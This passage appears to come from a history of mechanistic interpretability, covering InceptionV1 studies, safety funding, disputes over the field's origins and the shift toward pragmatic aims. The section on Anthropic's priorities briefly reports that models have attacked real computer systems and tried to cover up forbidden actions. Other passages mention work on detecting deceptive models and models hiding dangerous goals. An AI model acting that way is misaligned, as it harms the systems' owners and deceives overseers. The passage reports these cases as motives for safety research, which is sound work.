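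Gorton returned to feature visualization as well as to the image network, using it to help isolate what causes a feature to respond. Zimmermann and colleagues had failed to confirm that it could do this. Gorton supplemented it with photographs from ten levels of activation, so that the strongest responses would not dominate. Gorton also found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in one normalisation step, which significantly changed its behaviour. Studies that used the copy may therefore have described a slightly different network from the one in the Circuits thread.

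Gorton at first expected each feature to stay within one of the network's parallel branches of filters, and so trained an autoencoder on only one branch in each of the last two layers. Later autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b showed instead that many features are spread over several branches. Even the most specialised features had only about 80% of their positive weights in the branch with 5 × 5 filters. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work using autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of features active, and concluded that understanding the whole network would need automated methods.

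Anthropic's recent research still draws on the image work. On its list of interpretability papers, Anthropic says its study of transformers "builds heavily on" the Distill thread. The list also includes an October 2025 note on visual features and new forms of two of the old Clarity team's projects. Notes from December 2024 and February 2025 describe ways to compare the features of two models, which the team had called model diffing, and a July 2025 note describes AI agents that audit other models, partly with interpretability tools. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps a language model takes to respond to a single prompt. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had attempted something similar seven years earlier for a single photograph of a Labrador retriever.

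## Safety funding, academic researchers and disputes over origins, 2021 to 2026

In October 2021, while Olah's new team at Anthropic was adapting the circuits approach to language models, Open Philanthropy invited researchers elsewhere to apply for funding for similar work. Over the next few years, AI safety funding, training programmes and online forums turned one group's project into a large field. Many newcomers knew little about earlier research on vision or language networks. People who had done that research complained, and the dispute over credit grew into one about the field's origins.

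### Olah's call for proposals

Olah wrote the interpretability section of the call (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021, *Interpretability*). In it, he sets out in his own words the case for auditing that Hubinger had reported two years earlier. He adds a comparison with ordinary software, where programmers can read the code to find faults that nobody thought to test for. Olah wanted auditors to be able to read networks in the same way.

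The model to imitate was still an image classifier. Olah estimated that people had reverse-engineered about 30% of InceptionV1, counting by neurons, and considered no other network nearly as well understood. He suggested three ways to show that somebody fully understands a network:

- Go through the layers in order. For each neuron, assume that the descriptions of the neurons in the previous layer are correct, and show that the weights then produce the behaviour described.
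- Explain every weight, as one can explain why the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector are positive only at the bottom of the filter.
- Write the weights by hand, from the theory alone, and get a working copy.

By his account, the work on curve detectors had roughly met all three standards. But that circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

Olah also wanted methods that could discover unexpected algorithms, so they should not start from assumptions about what a network computes. A strict reading of this requirement rules out *Network Dissection* and TCAV, which test for concepts that people list in advance. Open Philanthropy funded David Bau, who had led *Network Dissection*, so it evidently did not apply the requirement that strictly.

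Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* that he was significantly more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier. That was in 2017, the year *Feature Visualization* appeared, so at least one leading safety researcher became more optimistic about this research only after the image work had produced results.

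### Grants to academics

Open Philanthropy made the resulting grants in April 2022. They totaled $16,604,737, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends. An earlier notice from Open Philanthropy gave the total as $15,700,072. Only six of the 24 named recipients were working on interpretability, and most of the others studied human feedback or truthful AI. Good Ventures does not list individual amounts.

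All six held university posts, and two came from computer vision. Bau had studied concept detectors in image networks at MIT, and Ruth Fong had worked on saliency methods at Oxford with Andrea Vedaldi, a co-author of the original saliency map paper. Surya Ganguli of Stanford was known for theoretical neuroscience. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel had begun studying the inner workings of language networks before the circuits articles appeared. Roger Grosse and Eugene Belilovsky were machine-learning researchers.

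Open Philanthropy continued to support Bau, by then at Northeastern University. It recommended a further $562,128 for his research on language models, and Good Ventures' *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) lists $72,062 for Sam Marks, a postdoctoral researcher in Bau's laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024) added $1,095,017, bringing the three grants to about $1.7 million. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1 million for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, who had helped develop TCAV. They planned to study to what extent language models form internal models of their users and of themselves.

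Safety money reached people whose methods came from vision research, but there is little sign that it redirected their research. In February 2022, two months before the funding round, Bau and Belinkov had already released a paper with two colleagues on where a language model stores facts. Bau's basic question, what the parts of a network represent, stayed much the same as in his work on image networks, though his funders' reasons for supporting the work changed.

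Other funders have since given similar reasons for funding interpretability. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models.

### New recruits and a separate conversation

Professors accounted for only a small part of the growth. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which began in 2021, as a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. Many recruits came because they believed language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding these models would reduce the danger. At some elite universities, student societies hosted free meals where students discussed existential risk and interpretability.

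Until mid-2023 this community mostly published on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and talked on Discord and Slack and at invitation-only workshops. Forum posts were quick to write, but academics who followed conferences and journals often didn't know the work existed. Some members opposed publication because a better understanding of AI might help people build dangerous systems sooner.

Meanwhile, language researchers had their own interpretability community. They had been publishing studies of the insides of language networks since 2016, and they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. In 2020, ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, gave interpretability its own track.

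### Complaints of rediscovery

When the newcomers began submitting papers to academic conferences, language researchers found much of the work familiar. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked in 2023 about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a network's activations contain particular information, such as whether a word is a verb. Belinkov complained that a paper on controlling language models ignored about five years of relevant work.

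Activation patching is a well-documented case of disputed origins. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. If copying the activation at "France" into a run about Italy changes the predicted capital from Rome to Paris, that activation carries information about the country. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, credited the technique to the 2022 paper by Bau, Belinkov and their colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two papers from 2020. They also point out that Nanda counted the technique as mechanistic interpretability but did not count the paper he credited for it.

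Safety researchers made similar criticisms. Casper (2023), in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, complained that people in the safety community often advised beginners to start a project instead of reading the literature. Casper had co-written a survey of interpretability with 21 subsections on different kinds of research. Only one was about circuits, and the safety community had done a significant part of the work in only four.

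Casper's main example was superposition. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and others described "entangled" representations, in which neurons mix several factors, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used both "polysemous" and "superposition" in work on words with several meanings. Casper also objected that Anthropic's activation function for making neurons easier to understand works by making neurons in a layer compete, a method AlexNet had used in some form ten years earlier.

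These terms overlap, but they don't all mean the same thing. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents one feature as (0.6, 0.8) and another as (−0.8, 0.6). The features are entangled because each neuron responds to both. But the two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron. No rotation can do that when two neurons store three features, as with pugs, collies and cars. Superposition, as in this second case, is one particularly awkward cause of entanglement. Casper's charge is stronger against the claim that superposition was a new idea. Besides Arora's work, he cites a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe on storing more concepts than a representation has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* added an account of when training produces such storage, and Casper judged that it discussed earlier work much more thoroughly than *Zoom In* had.

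Sparse autoencoders have a similar history. Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, traces them to 2011 course notes and a 2013 paper, and credits a 2017 method called SPINE with first applying them to learned representations of language. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, wrote this in the notes to a comic rap song about the dispute, where he also complains that most unfavourable evaluations of sparse autoencoders had little effect until influential insiders turned against the method. Potts has a stake in this, since his group made a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, but the dates he gives are easy to check. SPINE analysed fixed lists of numbers for individual words, not the activations of a working language model, so it anticipated the method but not much of what people later discovered with it.

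Readers made two main replies to Casper's post. One objected that "reinventing" was far too strong a word for overlaps such as the one Casper saw between circuits research and automatic program writing. This reader added that in many sciences, solving toy problems has led to theories that help with real ones. Another argued that reframing known ideas is valuable in itself. At a 2023 panel, Nanda conceded part of the complaint, agreeing that researchers like him had begun to engage with general machine-learning conferences but not with the specialised language venues that shared their goals.

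Amodei describes hostility in the opposite direction, writing that mechanistic interpretability sometimes meets "substantial cultural resistance" in academia. He cites reports that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected a popular workshop on "seemingly pretextual grounds". He qualifies these reports with "if true", and one rejected workshop is weak evidence about a whole profession. Still, language researchers would have complained less about a small, unfunded field. Saphra and Wiegreffe admit that the newcomers are responsible for interpretability's new popularity.

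### Communities and the four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the split as a historical accident. In 2020, machine learning research focused mostly on computer vision. At that year's ICML, over three times as many papers cited CVPR, the main vision conference, as cited any ACL language conference. Interpretability research focused mostly on saliency maps, so tracing circuits was a real departure. When the circuits researchers switched to language, they entered a field that already studied neurons, attention heads and the geometry of activations. Their methods continued that field's work, but they came from a different community, published in different places and had different concerns.

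According to this account, "mechanistic" now has four meanings. A 2018 study in which a language researcher probes a network for grammar would count as mechanistic under some of them but not others.

| Meaning | What counts | Does the 2018 probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | Yes |
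| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that grew out of circuits and AI safety | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

Some researchers use an even narrower technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads do not meet it because they account for only part of that path, although most people would choose them as the standard example of a mechanism.

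Saphra and Wiegreffe present good evidence that two communities existed, and few people on either side dispute it. Their claim that methods simply continued in language research needs a qualification, which they partly make themselves. Earlier studies had described individual attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. Saphra and Wiegreffe also come from one of the two communities, and they sort papers by where the lead authors entered the field and whom those authors know, so the boundary is partly a product of their sorting. Bau came from a vision laboratory, took safety grants and published with Belinkov, so he does not clearly belong to either community.

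### Amodei's history

Amodei (2025) centres his account on Olah. For decades, he writes, most people thought of neural networks as inscrutable black boxes, and Olah was among the first to attempt a systematic programme to understand all their parts. Anthropic then made this programme central to the company and applied it to language models.

Amodei makes the best version of this claim in a footnote. He grants that people have wondered about the computations inside neural networks for about 70 years, and have tried to explain particular behaviours for nearly as long, but he considers Olah unusual for "seriously pursuing a comprehensive effort to understand everything they do". The work on InceptionV1 supports this. Zeiler and Fergus studied AlexNet to improve it, and Bau counted concept detectors, but neither project set out to explain every neuron through its weights.

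Amodei has a stake in the subject because he runs the company that employs Olah, and his essay advertises jobs on its interpretability team. He also admits that what he saw at three employers influences his views. His history begins in 2014, about when Olah joined Google Brain, and omits Erhan, Zeiler, Mordvintsev and the other vision researchers whose methods Olah used. It can explain why the field became so ambitious, but it is a poor source on where the tools came from.

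### Neuroscience and connectionism

A history of ideas looks quite different. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older approach that models the mind as a network of simple units. Lee Sharkey is himself a mechanistic interpretability researcher and helped introduce sparse autoencoders to the field. His examples go well beyond tuning curves:

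- Connectionists wrote about representations spread over many units, and about adding several representations together in the same units, by 1990.
- Neuroscientists burn, cool or stimulate parts of the brain to find out what they do, and interpretability researchers switch neurons off for the same reason.
- Neuroscientists had studied cells that respond to mixtures of things, under the name "mixed selectivity", perhaps since 1998.

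On this view, polysemantic neurons caused a crisis around 2020 only because researchers had adopted some of neuroscience's ideas and not others. Sharkey calls the period from about 2012 to 2021 the field's "first wave" and includes Zeiler and Fergus in it. He would consider starting as early as 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues examined the first-layer weights of a small network.

One reader with a background in neuroscience objected that neuroscience can't claim many of these ideas alone, because they date from a time when psychology, neuroscience and AI overlapped. The same reader pointed out that researchers in nearly every science switch a part off to see what happens. These objections weaken some of Sharkey's parallels, but not the one about sparse coding, because sparse autoencoders can be traced quite specifically to Olshausen and Field. Sharkey calls his framing subjective.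 He also doubts that reading more neuroscience would have saved the field much time, and notes that few neuroscientists began studying image classifiers or language models.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the Bayreuth philosophers Kästner and Crook make the comparison with biology more precise. They use Distill as their case study and recommend strategies from the life sciences. They say researchers should break a behaviour into smaller functions, find the parts of the network that perform them, and then put the system back together. The handmade curve detectors fit this description closely. But Kästner and Crook are describing good practice, and a method can resemble one used in biology without having come from biologists.

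A harsher reader asked why Sharkey's history left out academic research on explainable AI. This critic suspected that the new name served to separate Olah's work from explanation methods with known weaknesses, and that the new methods kept failing in the same ways. The criticism has some merit, since by 2024 gradient-based attribution was again an ordinary tool of mechanistic interpretability, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. It is fair when aimed at researchers who assume that the label protects their results, but less fair to the circuits articles, because rebuilding the curve detectors by hand was a real test.

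### Safety as part of the definition

Bereska and Gavves make both ambition and a safety motive part of their definition of the field. The best argument for combining them is that the safety motive requires the ambition. An engineer who wants a more accurate classifier can stop once the pictures suggest an improvement, as Zeiler and Fergus did, but someone who fears that a model is hiding a dangerous goal has to examine all of it, because the goal might lie in any part left unexamined. Olah reasons this way in his call for proposals, where he asks for methods with a plausible path to a full understanding.

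People can also want completeness for reasons other than safety, as *Zoom In* showed with its appeal to cell biology. Kästner and Crook want to know how whole systems work so that regulators can trust them, and their example is an airport scanner that a written label might fool. They call this safety too, but they mean preventing ordinary failures of machines in use, whereas Bereska and Gavves write about preventing "catastrophic outcomes". People who agree that safety motivates the field may therefore have different dangers in mind.

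### Where the histories conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the four accounts trace different things.

| Account | What it traces | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Saphra and Wiegreffe | Communities and their vocabulary | The 2020 circuits articles in computer vision |
| Amodei | An effort to understand whole networks | Olah's work at Google, about 2014 |
| Sharkey | Concepts, methods and standards | Neuroscience and connectionism, decades before AlexNet |
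| Bereska and Gavves | Aims | No date; wherever full reverse engineering and concern for safety meet |

The starting dates hardly conflict. Sharkey says the concepts are old, Amodei says nobody had pursued them so thoroughly, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say a separate community formed later. These claims can all be true. Amodei and Sharkey also both credit earlier work for the idea of superposition. Amodei traces it to Arora's 2016 paper and to older mathematics, and Sharkey traces it to Olshausen and Field and to a 2016 post by Gabriel Goh, who later joined the Clarity team.

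Accounts conflict over what was new in the research on language models. Amodei writes that Anthropic developed basic mathematical foundations for interpreting these models in 2021, while Saphra and Wiegreffe see a continuation of existing research. Splitting an attention head into two readable tables and explaining how heads combine were substantial advances, but training probes, patching activations and naming neurons were not.

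Researchers also disagree about whether the definition of mechanistic interpretability should include a safety motive. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the motive as a fact about one community, so historians can still ask how many people shared it. This makes their approach more useful for studying the field's origins, even if it is an imperfect way to classify researchers.

### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

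The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" kept widening after 2024. A 2026 forum post, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, warns newcomers that papers from 2022 and early 2023 used the term for reverse engineering, whereas it now covers any use of a model's internals to understand its behaviour. People now call the old project "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One reader thought it perverse to apply the term to probes, which need not reveal any mechanism.

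The wider meaning of "mechanistic" suited a change of plan at the large companies. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. That December, Smith, Nanda and six other colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. They defined "mechanistic" work as any work about weights or activations.

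Anthropic has moved the same way. Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully but now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may learn less by reading their outputs. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Safety is now a stronger and more immediate motive than in any of the earlier work, and it has led the team away from seeking the complete understanding that Bereska and Gavves thought this motive implied.

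Others have renewed the ambitious project, including Nick Cammarata, who had led the study of curve detectors and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026 he returned to InceptionV1 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the network's polysemantic neurons, including the famous one for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He attributes the seeming incoherence of its later layers to flaws in the network's design and weak tools. He reports that ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, make 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. The Clarity team found almost no easily interpreted neurons when it first studied that layer.

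If this holds up, researchers could study neurons directly and often wouldn't need sparse autoencoders. But a new network that is easy to interpret does not by itself show what made the old one hard to interpret, because a better design might also reduce the pressure to store several features in one neuron. "Easy to interpret" is also a judgment, and the Tübingen experiments gave reason to check such judgments. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

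Sharkey proposes another way to continue, which is to split up the weights instead of the activations. A small layer shows the idea. Its weights, written row by row, are the sum of two parts:

(2, 1; 1, 2) = (1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5)

Given the input (1, 1), the layer outputs (3, 3). The part with 1.5s produces all of this output, so deleting the other part doesn't change it. Given (1, −1), only the part with 0.5s matters. Parameter decomposition searches for parts like these, which add up to the original weights, and only a few are needed for each input. Because the parts must add up, they can't leave out any of the original weights, but one reader objected that a large part that nobody can explain may remain. Sharkey acknowledged in 2025 that the methods did not yet work reliably on large networks.

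In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno set out the programme of a 2026 ICML workshop built around the continuing debate between the pragmatic and ambitious camps. More than 600 people attended the previous workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025.

### Back in computer vision

By then the approach had returned to computer vision, partly imported from work on language models. On the website of *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a workshop at CVPR 2025, the organisers describe mechanistic interpretability as transformative for language models but underused in vision, without mentioning that it started there. The listed organisers, Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues, include established vision researchers such as Philip Torr of Oxford. A funding request for the workshop, *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, also appeared on Manifund,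 a crowdfunding site popular with effective altruists.

Some vision and safety researchers worked together on interpretability. Yossi Gandelsman, for example, wrote two papers explaining the internals of CLIP, a network that the Clarity team had studied in 2021. His co-authors included Alexei Efros, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

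A year later the workshop dropped "mechanistic" from its title. CVPR's *How Do Vision Models Work* presents the 2026 event as an expansion from mechanistic analysis to a broader science of vision models. Language researchers had instead kept the word and broadened its meaning. It still appears elsewhere at the conference, for instance in a paper on image generators listed in CVPR's *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2026).

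Another paper at that workshop, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), by Gerasimos Chatzoudis and six colleagues, applies a method recently developed for language models to image models. A cross-layer transcoder imitates a network's layers using sparse features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. The paper cites work from both traditions, feature visualization and *Network Dissection*, as earlier ways of interpreting vision models.

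Some methods transfer less easily from language to vision. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) explains that language researchers usually treat a transformer as a graph, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the connections between them as edges. They cut edges by patching activations and keep the ones that a behaviour depends on. Vision researchers had mostly continued to build circuits from neurons, channels or features, as *Zoom In* did. Patching is easier with language prompts because a researcher can change a single name and leave the rest of the sentence alone, whereas replacing a dog with a cat in a photograph changes thousands of pixels.

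The two groups share some software. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for text-to-image models, includes a survey of existing tools. Researchers can use the libraries dictionary_learning and Overcomplete to train sparse autoencoders on both language and vision models. Prisma does for vision and video models roughly what the popular TransformerLens does for language models. But according to the survey, vision tools are newer and less unified than language tools.
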